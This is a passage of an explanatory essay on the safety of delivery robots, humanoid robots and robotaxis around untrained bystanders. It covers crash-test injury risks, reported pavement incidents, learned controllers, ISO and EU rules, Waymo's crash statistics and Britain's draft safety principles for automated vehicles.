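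Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, therefore drove a robot into crash-test dummies at a Swiss car-testing centre. The robot, called Qolo, carries people who cannot use their legs. It weighs 60 kg when empty, similar to some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. The dummies it hit represented a child of three to five, about a metre tall and weighing 15 kg, and an average American man, 1.8 metres tall and weighing 81.5 kg.

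The robot hit stationary dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres a second. The highest speed represents a head-on collision between a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second and a person walking towards it at 1.6. Sensors in the dummies measured forces, accelerations and chest compression, and the researchers converted these measurements into probabilities of injury.

| Part hit | Weight of robot | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
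|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head | 133 kg | Very low risk | Very low risk | 14% chance of serious head injury |
| Child's chest | 60 kg | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% chance of serious injury |
| Child's chest | 133 kg | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% chance of serious injury |
| Adult's shin | 133 kg | 8% chance of fracture | 15% chance of fracture | 33% chance of fracture |

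At 3.1 metres a second, the child also had a 20% chance of a serious neck injury. Car safety assessors treat a 5% chance of serious injury as acceptable and 20% as the upper limit.

Severity varies between people mainly because of height. A bumper that hits a man on the shin can hit a small child in the chest or head. A broken shin counts as a moderate injury on the scale the researchers used, so the adult's 33% and the child's 32% refer to very different outcomes.

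These tests show that a robot's severity column on the risk grid may depend on who is nearby, although the worked example in the first section assumed that it did not. A broken shin that keeps a man off work for some weeks would be "marginal" on the American defence grid, but a fractured skull that permanently disables a child would be "critical". An assessor who rates the hazard for an average adult could choose the wrong column as well as the wrong row.

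Paez-Granados and Billard also cite evidence that women over 70 are 1.89 times as likely to suffer such a fracture. Multiplying the figures in the table by 1.89 gives a woman of that age about a 15% chance of a broken shin at 1.0 metre a second, the same as the average man's at 1.5. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not obtain a suitably equipped female dummy.

Injury data for young children are scarce, so the researchers scaled the child's injury probabilities from adult data, which makes those results uncertain too. The pattern of low risk at 1.5 metres a second and high risk at 3.1 is more reliable than the exact percentages.

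### A slow robot can still knock somebody over

The gentlest collisions had little effect on the child dummy's head, but the falls that followed could be severe. Paez-Granados and Billard calculate that hitting the concrete was more likely than not to cause a serious head injury in seven of the 14 child trials and one of the three adult falls. The robot's speed made little difference because the head falls from the same height however hard the push was.

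These figures overstate the danger of an ordinary bump, because a dummy cannot step back or put out a hand. They measure how bad a fall could be, but not how often a push would cause one. A healthy adult who sees the robot coming will usually stay upright, but a frail person or someone facing away may fall.

A low speed limit protects people well from a robot's impact, but less well from a resulting fall. On a busy pavement, the robot also has to avoid nudging people.

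### Why speed matters more than weight

Reducing the robot's weight helps less than one might expect. When two objects collide, the energy available to damage them depends on an "effective mass", which is always less than the mass of the lighter object. Paez-Granados and Billard use this formula in a computer model of a robot hitting a child's head:

effective mass = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ robot's mass + 1 ÷ head's mass)

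The head of the child dummy weighs 2.7 kg. For a 60 kg robot, the effective mass is 1 ÷ (1/60 + 1/2.7), or about 2.58 kg. For a 20 kg robot, it is 2.38 kg, so removing two-thirds of the robot's weight reduces the impact energy by only 8%. Halving the speed reduces it by 75%, because energy depends on the square of the speed. Weight makes much difference only when the robot is very light, such as at 5 kg, where the effective mass is 1.75 kg.

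This simple calculation treats the head as separate from the body. Weight matters more when the robot hits the chest, as the table shows, and matters a great deal if the robot runs over somebody or pins them against a wall.

Soft surfaces also help. In the model, replacing the hard nylon bumper with rubber reduced the standard measure of head injury by up to 93%. Unlike a sensor, padding works even when the robot has not detected anybody. It would not stop a person from falling, though.

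Paez-Granados and Billard also suggest that robots should recognise children and elderly people and take extra care near them. This could reduce the risk when recognition works, but recognition can fail, as when Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. A robot would not need to estimate anyone's age if it drove as though everybody might be a small child.

Some delivery robots on American pavements go faster than these results would support. Coco Robotics says its robots have a top speed of about 5 mph, or 2.2 metres a second. If a person walking at 1.5 metres a second collided head-on with one at that speed, their combined speed would be 3.7 metres a second, faster than in any of the crash tests. The robot's sensors will normally slow it down first, so the comparison applies when they fail.

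### The people on the pavement

Residents often learn about delivery robots by encountering one. Serve Robotics runs about 2,000 of them in American cities. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that "nobody knows why these things exist when you show up the first day", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). He says the company always talks to city officials before it arrives, which may prepare the officials but leaves pedestrians as untrained bystanders.

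Kashani also told the Los Angeles Times that more than 20 American states have passed laws broadly permitting pavement robots. Legal permission does not give the robots a pedestrian's ability to negotiate with other people, and the lack of that ability was the problem in West Hollywood.

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter there when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. He sped up to pass it, the robot stopped suddenly, and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that Serve admitted a safety system for predicting pedestrians' paths and giving way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state".

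Serve did not explain how the robot came to block Chaney while giving way. Perhaps the two kept reacting to each other, like people who step aside in the same direction in a corridor. If so, a test with a pedestrian who follows a fixed path would not have revealed the problem. People on foot usually resolve this with a glance or a gesture, and a scooter user has less room to sidestep.

Stopping was also a poor response, because Chaney was already trying to pass and the stop did nothing to slow him. Chaney added that the robot backed into him after the collision, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. He said his scooter had malfunctioned since. Serve admitted that its robot got in his way, which makes online commenters' accusation that he staged the crash hard to believe. The company said it regretted the incident and would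 improve the robots' navigation.

Blind pedestrians cannot see the cues that sighted people use to predict a robot's movements. Serve Robotics says that its robots' expressive eyes help to signal what they are about to do, and that pedestrians also watch which way the wheels turn. Hjemly and Alsos (2021), in *Trusting Autonomous Systems*, point out that bystanders can judge what a machine is going to do only from its behaviour or from what its operator tells them. A silent robot with no operator nearby may therefore give a blind pedestrian almost no information.

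Haben Girma, a deafblind disability-rights lawyer, tested this in Mountain View, California. In an account on her website, Girma (2020) describes stopping with her guide dog in front of a robot from Starship, another delivery company. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and go round. It stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. This avoided a collision, but she had to find a way past an object she could not see.

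Coco has since begun sending BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, data on the pavement hazards its robots detect, according to *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026). This could help people who use the app, but a robot would still have to behave safely around a blind person who doesn't.

### Injuries that a slow robot can cause

Limiting a robot's speed does not protect people who are moving quickly themselves. On 22 October 2025, Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City, collided with a robot delivering for Uber Eats. He says it suddenly cut in front of him and he went over the handlebars, breaking his collarbone and suffering a concussion. *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, gives the robot's top speed as 8 km/h. Much of the force of the crash probably came from the bicycle's speed.

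The robot reportedly tried to leave and finish its delivery until people nearby, who were untrained, blocked it with their legs. A robot that drives off may hurt somebody lying beside its wheels, as the Cruise car did in San Francisco. A better rule would be for the robot to wait until a person has checked the scene.

Avride, the robot's maker, said that it knew of the incident but could say little because of the legal proceedings. It also said that it programs its vehicles to follow traffic and safety rules strictly, and its website claimed that collisions with people never happen. Shannon's account of the crash remains an allegation, although a witness described him flying through the air. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a similar allegation against Starship, in a lawsuit by a parking attendant who says a robot knocked her down in 2023.

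A robot can also injure people without touching them. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that a delivery robot in Estonia moved into traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people. Crash tests with dummies cannot measure this kind of harm because it comes from other vehicles, and a light, padded robot could cause the same accident as a heavy one.

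In March 2026, two robots broke the glass of bus shelters in Chicago within three days. According to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*, the first belonged to Serve, which said that all three of its sensor systems had failed to detect the glass. Using three kinds of sensor gives little protection if all of them can miss the same material. Serve later changed how its robots operate near bus shelters. Nobody was hurt, although people often wait behind that glass. The Bristol team's survey for a care-home robot had included full-height mirrors, and a similar survey of a city pavement could have listed glass shelters.

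The second robot was Coco's. The company called the crash rare and the first of its kind in more than a million miles, as The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports. It also agreed to pay for the repair, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. One crash is too few to estimate a rate, because a single crash in a million miles is compatible, with 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in about 180,000 miles.

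Robots can block a pavement even when none of them has broken down. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots leaving their Chicago base rerouted at the same moment and clustered on the pavement. The company blamed a "deployment error" and apologised, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A runner filmed the robots and complained mildly about her crowded route. A wheelchair user might have had to go into the road to get past them. The cause was similar to that of the hospital lift queue, since each robot needed only a little space but they all needed it at once.

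Glendale, in California, has imposed a moratorium on delivery robots, and Chicago has banned their expansion. Other cities are exploring whether the robots could help to pay for better pavements, according to WSOC TV's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Kashani argues that each robot delivery replaces a car journey and so makes the city safer. He may be right overall, but the people who gain from fewer cars are not necessarily the ones who encounter the robots on the pavement.

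### When switching off makes a robot fall

If a four-wheeled delivery robot misbehaves, cutting the power and applying the brakes will usually make it safe. It may obstruct somebody, as Serve's robot did, but it won't topple over. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, it can fall on whoever is standing next to it.

A rough calculation shows how dangerous this could be. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall topples forward like a plank, with its feet as the pivot. A child 1.05 metres tall, the height of the dummy in the crash tests, is standing 1.3 metres in front of it. The robot's head reaches the child's at this speed, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the fraction is how far the robot's head has dropped as a share of its height:

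speed = √(3 × g × height × fraction) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7 × 0.38) ≈ 4.4 metres a second

That is well above the 3.1 metres a second that gave the child dummy a 14% chance of serious head injury. A lighter robot would fall just as fast, because the formula does not include weight. A real robot might crumple at the knees and hit more slowly, or already be walking forward and hit harder.

The usual factory advice, to press the emergency stop when a machine does something alarming, can be dangerous with a humanoid robot. If the button simply cuts the power, a frightened parent who presses it may cause the robot to fall on a child beside it. Workers can be trained to clear the space first, but a bystander has no reason to suspect that the button could make things worse.

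Engineers can make an emergency stop gentler by having the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off. This is probably the best general solution, but it needs a working battery, motors and balance software. If the emergency is a fault in the balance software, the robot has to rely on that same software to sit down safely. A simple, separate program for crouching would reduce this dependence, though it would still need working motors.

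Keeping people at a distance is more reliable. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall, keeping everybody at least two metres away protects them from a simple fall, whatever its cause. A warehouse can do this with a fence, but in a shop or a home it would defeat the purpose of having the robot. Designers can also add a third leg or a wheeled base, or make the robot shorter. A child-sized robot could still knock over a toddler, but the robot's head would fall a shorter distance.

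### Movements that nobody wrote

Engineers increasingly train humanoid robots to move instead of programming each movement by hand. In a common approach, a program controls a simulated robot and receives points for results such as staying upright, moving in the right direction and saving energy. The program tries many variations, and training makes those that earn more points more likely. After millions of attempts, the simulated robot may walk well and recover from a hard push, although the engineers never specified how it should move its arms.

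Suppose that during training the simulated robot flings out its left arm, and this helps it recover from a push on the right. The movement earns points, so training reinforces it. If the simulation contains no people, training does not penalise the robot for hitting one. In a shopping centre, somebody bumps into the real robot's right side, and the arm swings into a child on its left. The controller has done what the training rewarded, and no component has failed.

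In the airport scenario of Salvini and colleagues, the programmers wrote the arm movement themselves, so a reviewer could have found it in the code and asked who might be standing there. A learned controller stores its behaviour in a large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to "throw the arm out", so testers have to provoke the movement to see it. They might push the robot from eight directions and record a safe recovery each time, but a push from a ninth direction, or on a slippery floor, could produce a different recovery.

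Engineers can put people into the simulation and deduct points when the robot hits them. This should help with the kinds of people and behaviour that the engineers think to include. A separate program can also limit how fast and how far the arms move, regardless of what the controller commands. But a robot that cannot swing its arm may fall over. The designers then have to decide whether a fast arm or a falling robot is more dangerous, which depends on who is nearby.

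Retraining a robot to walk more smoothly may also change how it recovers from a push, just as Waymo's new prediction software changed how its cars behaved around school buses. Earlier push tests were done on the old controller, so their results may no longer hold.

### A standard that stops at the factory gate

Until recently, no ISO safety standard dealt with industrial robots that balance actively. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the driverless truck standard excludes these robots, the industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in factories.

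ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, it was a committee draft, an early stage at which experts comment on the text, while the revised ISO 13482 was much closer to publication. A second part of ISO 25785, on integrating these robots into workplaces, will follow. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026.

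The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will not cover humanoids among the public. It applies to industrial environments, which the draft defines as workplaces "where the public is excluded or restricted from access". For other places, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A maker could therefore meet the new standard in full without any evidence that its humanoid is safe in a supermarket.

Starting with factories is reasonable because managers there can train workers, mark out the space where a robot might fall and investigate every accident. That experience could improve a later standard for public places, but some of it will not transfer. For example, a requirement to keep clear of a robot that is about to fall works only for people who know the requirement and can recognise the warning.

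### Bystanders and learning machines in EU law

The European Union regulates machinery by law as well as through voluntary standards. Its new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. Some older summaries give 14 January, the date in the published text before it was corrected. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* lists the directive and the regulation as legislation related to the draft standard for service robots.

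The regulation defines an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, which is any area in or around the machine where a person's health or safety is at risk. A passer-by, trained or not, counts as exposed as soon as she enters that area. Under the European drone rules, by contrast, her status depends on what she knows and whether she has agreed to take part. A sensible danger zone for a humanoid would extend at least as far as the robot could reach if it fell.

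This definition is broad enough to protect bystanders, but it does not set a stricter limit for them than for workers. The maker still has to work out who might enter the zone and what they would do there. If the maker considers only attentive adults, the assessment could miss the child on the floor, even though the law plainly covers her.

The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change as the machine learns. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale from the way the maker intends that behaviour to evolve. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must still be able to correct the machine. Before sale, an independent body must assess any learning component that performs a safety function, such as detecting people.

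These requirements fit a robot that keeps learning in a customer's home. It is less clear how far they apply to a controller that engineers train in advance and then freeze, because it no longer evolves. But either kind of robot could swing its arm into a child. The general duty to assess risk still covers the frozen controller, but the maker has to find a dangerous movement before assessing it.

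A defined movement space can limit where a robot with learned behaviour walks and how far it reaches, without anyone having to predict each movement, much as a containment boundary limits where a drone flies. A humanoid that loses its balance at the edge of the space can still fall outside it, so whoever sets the boundary needs to leave room for a fall.

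## Whether lower average harm is enough

If a robotaxi fleet injures fewer people, including pedestrians, per mile than human drivers do, a company can argue that separate criteria for emergent behaviour and untrained bystanders are unnecessary. The injury total already includes anyone hurt when a car does something nobody specified, and any injured child who did not know how the car would behave. Hazard lists and briefings help predict and prevent harm, so they matter less once somebody has measured the harm itself. Separate criteria could even lead to more deaths if a regulator bans a fleet for odd but harmless behaviour and more dangerous human drivers replace it.

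### Waymo's record

This argument is much stronger than it was a few years ago, because Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
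|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Anybody seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals come from a standard calculation on the counts, which treats the human figures as exact. Those figures are inexact, partly because many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by assuming 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and Waymo's seven crashes would still be 89% fewer.

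Waymo produced these figures itself, and journal reviewers have not checked them. They use the same method as Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, which covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. In that study, Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes for pedestrians and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Outsiders can check much of the work, because Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal regulator and publishes the data behind its comparison.

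The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re addressed the last of these by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Even if they injured pedestrians half as often as average drivers (an invented figure), Waymo's seven crashes would still be 85% fewer than theirs over the same distance.

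Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). There is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer pedestrians on those roads.

### What the count leaves out

Waymo counts a crash only if its car made contact with something. This is reasonable because police records leave out vehicles that made no contact. However, if a driver swerves round a stationary robotaxi and hits a cyclist, Waymo's total leaves out the injury. It also leaves out any harm to a patient whose ambulance cannot get past one. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus is not counted either, unless it hits somebody.

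So the total includes only some of the injuries caused by strange behaviour. Several of the failures described in earlier sections would not change Waymo's figures.

### Koopman and Widen's criteria

Koopman and Widen call lower net harm necessary but insufficient. They propose that an acceptable automated vehicle should meet six criteria at once:

- It causes no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions and comparable vehicles.
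- It does not transfer risk onto vulnerable people.
- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human.
- Its maker follows the industry's own safety standards.
- Each of its behaviours is acceptably safe, as well as the vehicle overall.
- Its maker deals with ethical concerns, such as openness about crashes and who answers for them.

The second criterion is the most direct challenge to averages. In this invented example, a city replaces its human drivers with robotaxis:

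| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Suppose total deaths fall by 40% but pedestrian deaths rise by half. A defender of the total can argue that most people would be safer overall because they both ride and walk. That is reasonable for people who do both in average amounts, but not for a child who walks to school or a person who cannot afford a robotaxi, and these people have not agreed to the trade-off.

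Waymo's figures show the opposite pattern. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, while injury crashes overall fell by 82%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash that falls faster than the total becomes a smaller share of it. Pedestrian crashes would have been about 9% of the human drivers' injury crashes, but were about 4% of Waymo's.

Another company's design could still shift risk towards pedestrians. Uber's one-second pause before braking, for example, spared the people in the car from violent stops after false alarms but left less time to stop for a pedestrian.

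An average for all pedestrians can also hide a rise in harm to some of them. If wheelchair users were involved in 1% of the human drivers' pedestrian crashes (an invented share), then at the human rate Waymo's cars would be expected to have about one such crash in 271 million miles. The cars could be twice as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, and nobody could tell from the record so far.

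The third criterion, against negligent driving, concerns how the harm happens. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but causes every remaining death by rolling through stop signs. They argue that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a person from responsibility for a homicide, and think the same should apply to a computer driver.

Averages are a poor guide to this kind of fault. If a Waymo had dragged a pedestrian as the Cruise car did, Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from seven to eight, and the reduction in such crashes would have fallen from 93% to 91%.

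Another reason for this criterion is that traffic rules are the only training most bystanders have had. An adult on a crossing relies on a red light much as a child relies on a school bus's signals.

Koopman and Widen do not want companies to use the rules to excuse crashes, though. A fleet that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, with every crash blamed on the driver behind. They would count those crashes too, as Waymo does. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169.

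Much of their case is about what the public will accept, not what it ought to accept. They cite a survey in which people found a vehicle four or five times as safe as a human driver tolerable, but considered the risk broadly acceptable only if the vehicle was a hundred times as safe. Waymo is about 13 times as safe as human drivers on pedestrian injuries. They also argue that nobody could measure net harm early on, when each robotaxi company claimed only a few million miles. That objection no longer applies to Waymo for injuries, but it still applies for deaths.

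### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare per mile that a clean record proves little until it is very long. Suppose deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of none in *n* miles is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

The earlier calculations about trial hours without a failure used the same rule.

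Koopman and Widen give a rate of one death per 74 million miles for all American road users, based on 2022 data. Pedestrians are roughly a sixth of those killed, so about one pedestrian is killed every 440 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more deadly to pedestrians than this, a fleet would have to drive three times that distance, or about 1.3 billion miles, without killing a pedestrian. If it killed one, it would have to drive about 2.1 billion miles.

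Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would need about five more years to reach 1.3 billion. It might need fewer miles, because the national rate includes motorways, where few people walk, and the rate on city streets is probably higher.

Waymo does not yet publish deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Even if none of its 271.3 million miles had involved a pedestrian's death, the upper bound on its rate of such deaths would be one per 90 million miles, about five times the human rate. Average human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering 271.3 million miles without killing a pedestrian, so a record without such deaths would hardly distinguish Waymo from them.

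The injury figures make a fivefold death rate very unlikely. There are a thirteenth as many injury crashes, so each would have to be about 65 times as likely to kill for the death rate to be five times as high. Koopman and Widen warn that nobody yet knows how accurately injury rates predict deaths, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

### Updates and failures that cars share

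The 3/n rule assumes that every mile is an independent trial of the same machine. Software updates change the machine, so miles driven with the old version may provide little evidence about the new one. Waymo pools miles across releases for the crash comparison because dividing them by release would weaken the statistics.

In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove nearly four million miles a week. At that rate, it would have to drive for just over two weeks after an update without injuring a pedestrian to show, from road data alone, that the new software was no worse than a human driver. Showing that it was no worse than Waymo's own average would take about seven months without such an injury, and a company may have replaced the software several times by then. The release that caused Waymo cars to pass stopped school buses was on the road for about three months, and Waymo reported no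 collisions from the fault.

A fault that strikes many cars at once is even harder to rule out from mileage, because the relevant count is the number of times a company has taken the risk. Suppose it has issued 50 updates without a disaster. The upper bound on the chance of a disaster is then 3/50, or 6% per update, whether the fleet has driven a million miles or a billion. If each update had a 1% chance of killing 100 people, there would still be a 60% chance of getting through all 50 without a death, and the average harm would look very low until a disaster happened.

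Companies can limit this risk by releasing software gradually. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they commonly start a new type of automated vehicle on a small scale and expand if nothing surprising happens. Sending each update to a few cars first would limit the harm from faults that can occur in a single car. But it would not have revealed the San Francisco queue for remote assistance, which took hundreds of cars to form.

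Waymo tests each software release before deployment and uses a safety case to argue that the risk is reasonable. It doesn't rely on average harm to approve a release. It says that the crash comparison cannot establish what is safe enough, and that the comparison is used afterwards to check the approval process. Waymo's practice therefore gives little support to the view that a good average makes other criteria unnecessary.

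### The cost of delay

The best reply to these doubts is that waiting also leads to deaths. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, modelled this in 2017 and found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for nearly perfect ones. Waymo cites this study in its defence.

Waymo has had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. At that rate, taking the whole fleet off the road for a month would lead to about 52 more injury crashes if average human drivers did the same driving. Pedestrians would be hurt in about five of them. The number would be lower if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home.

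This is a strong argument against a long ban on a fleet with Waymo's record, but a much weaker one against a narrow restriction. If streets near schools at opening and closing time account for 2% of the fleet's miles (an invented share), keeping the cars off those streets at those times would cause about one extra injury crash a month. A regulator can enforce separate criteria mostly through such restrictions, without withdrawing a fleet that is safer overall.

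The RAND argument also applies only if the fleet is already safer than human drivers. Some developers ask the public to accept a higher risk now so that the technology will improve. Koopman and Widen regard this as another transfer of risk, from future road users to present ones.

Another objection is that human drivers do not face such tests. A learner passes a short examination without having to drive a billion miles first. American law also lets people buy tall, heavy vehicles that protect their occupants at some added risk to pedestrians. Critics can fairly complain if a regulator demands more evidence for robotaxis merely because they are unfamiliar.

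A good safety record does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light and kills somebody, so the negligence criterion holds autonomous vehicles to a standard that human drivers already face. Because one faulty software release can affect a whole fleet, it is also reasonable to ask developers for evidence that nobody would ask of a learner driver.

### The British approach

Britain has put some of these criteria into law, though none of them yet applies. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The statement must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them.

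The second aim concerns total harm. The first sets a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. The Act also requires a vehicle to be capable of driving legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car that hurt nobody but regularly ran stop signs could therefore fail, much as it would under Koopman and Widen's criterion on negligence.

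The Act does not specify how to treat a fall in total deaths that leaves pedestrians worse off. PACTS (2024), a road-safety charity, noted that the government had promised a fairness principle to prevent harm to vulnerable road users. The Department for Transport published the draft principles in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under Principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around people such as pedestrians, children and disabled people.

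In the invented city, the rise from 20 pedestrian deaths to 30 would probably count as disproportionate. A rise from 20 to 21 might not, although Koopman and Widen would reject any net transfer onto vulnerable people. In one place the consultation is stricter than the draft. It says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, whereas the word "disproportionate" allows a group to become somewhat less safe.

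According to the Department for Transport, many people who answered an earlier call for evidence wanted the stricter version, in which every group becomes safer, and 85% of those who answered the relevant question supported a principle of equality and fairness. There were only 80 responses, none from a disability group, so they are weak evidence of public opinion.

Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, criticise the wording for other reasons. Their law firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, while the draft only has them "seeking to" do so. It also thinks "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. Changing both phrases would make the duty clearer, but an inspector would still have to decide what meets it.

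The draft sets no numerical target. The department expects British trials to be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and the 3/n rule supports this expectation. Britain has one road death per 192 million miles, a figure Koopman and Widen also give, so a fleet would need to drive 576 million miles without a death for a statistically significant result. That is more than twice what Waymo has driven in all its cities. The department would instead judge behaviour, using simulation, test tracks and road trials. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports this choice on behalf of the technology industry, but asks for further guidance on what the principles mean.

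Principle 10 would make the comparison with human drivers stricter. Any data used should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's comparison with all drivers in American cities would not qualify.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The department still has to analyse the responses, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement. Until they approve it, the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act.

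The draft principles focus on the individual vehicle and its features, so they are better suited to a car that fails to detect a wheelchair than to 800 cars that all request help at once. Principle 8 requires a vehicle to interact safely with the emergency services, but each car in a blocked street could meet that requirement individually. The government would have to address fleet-wide failures through operator licensing and its yearly review of fleet performance, and it is still developing the rules for both.
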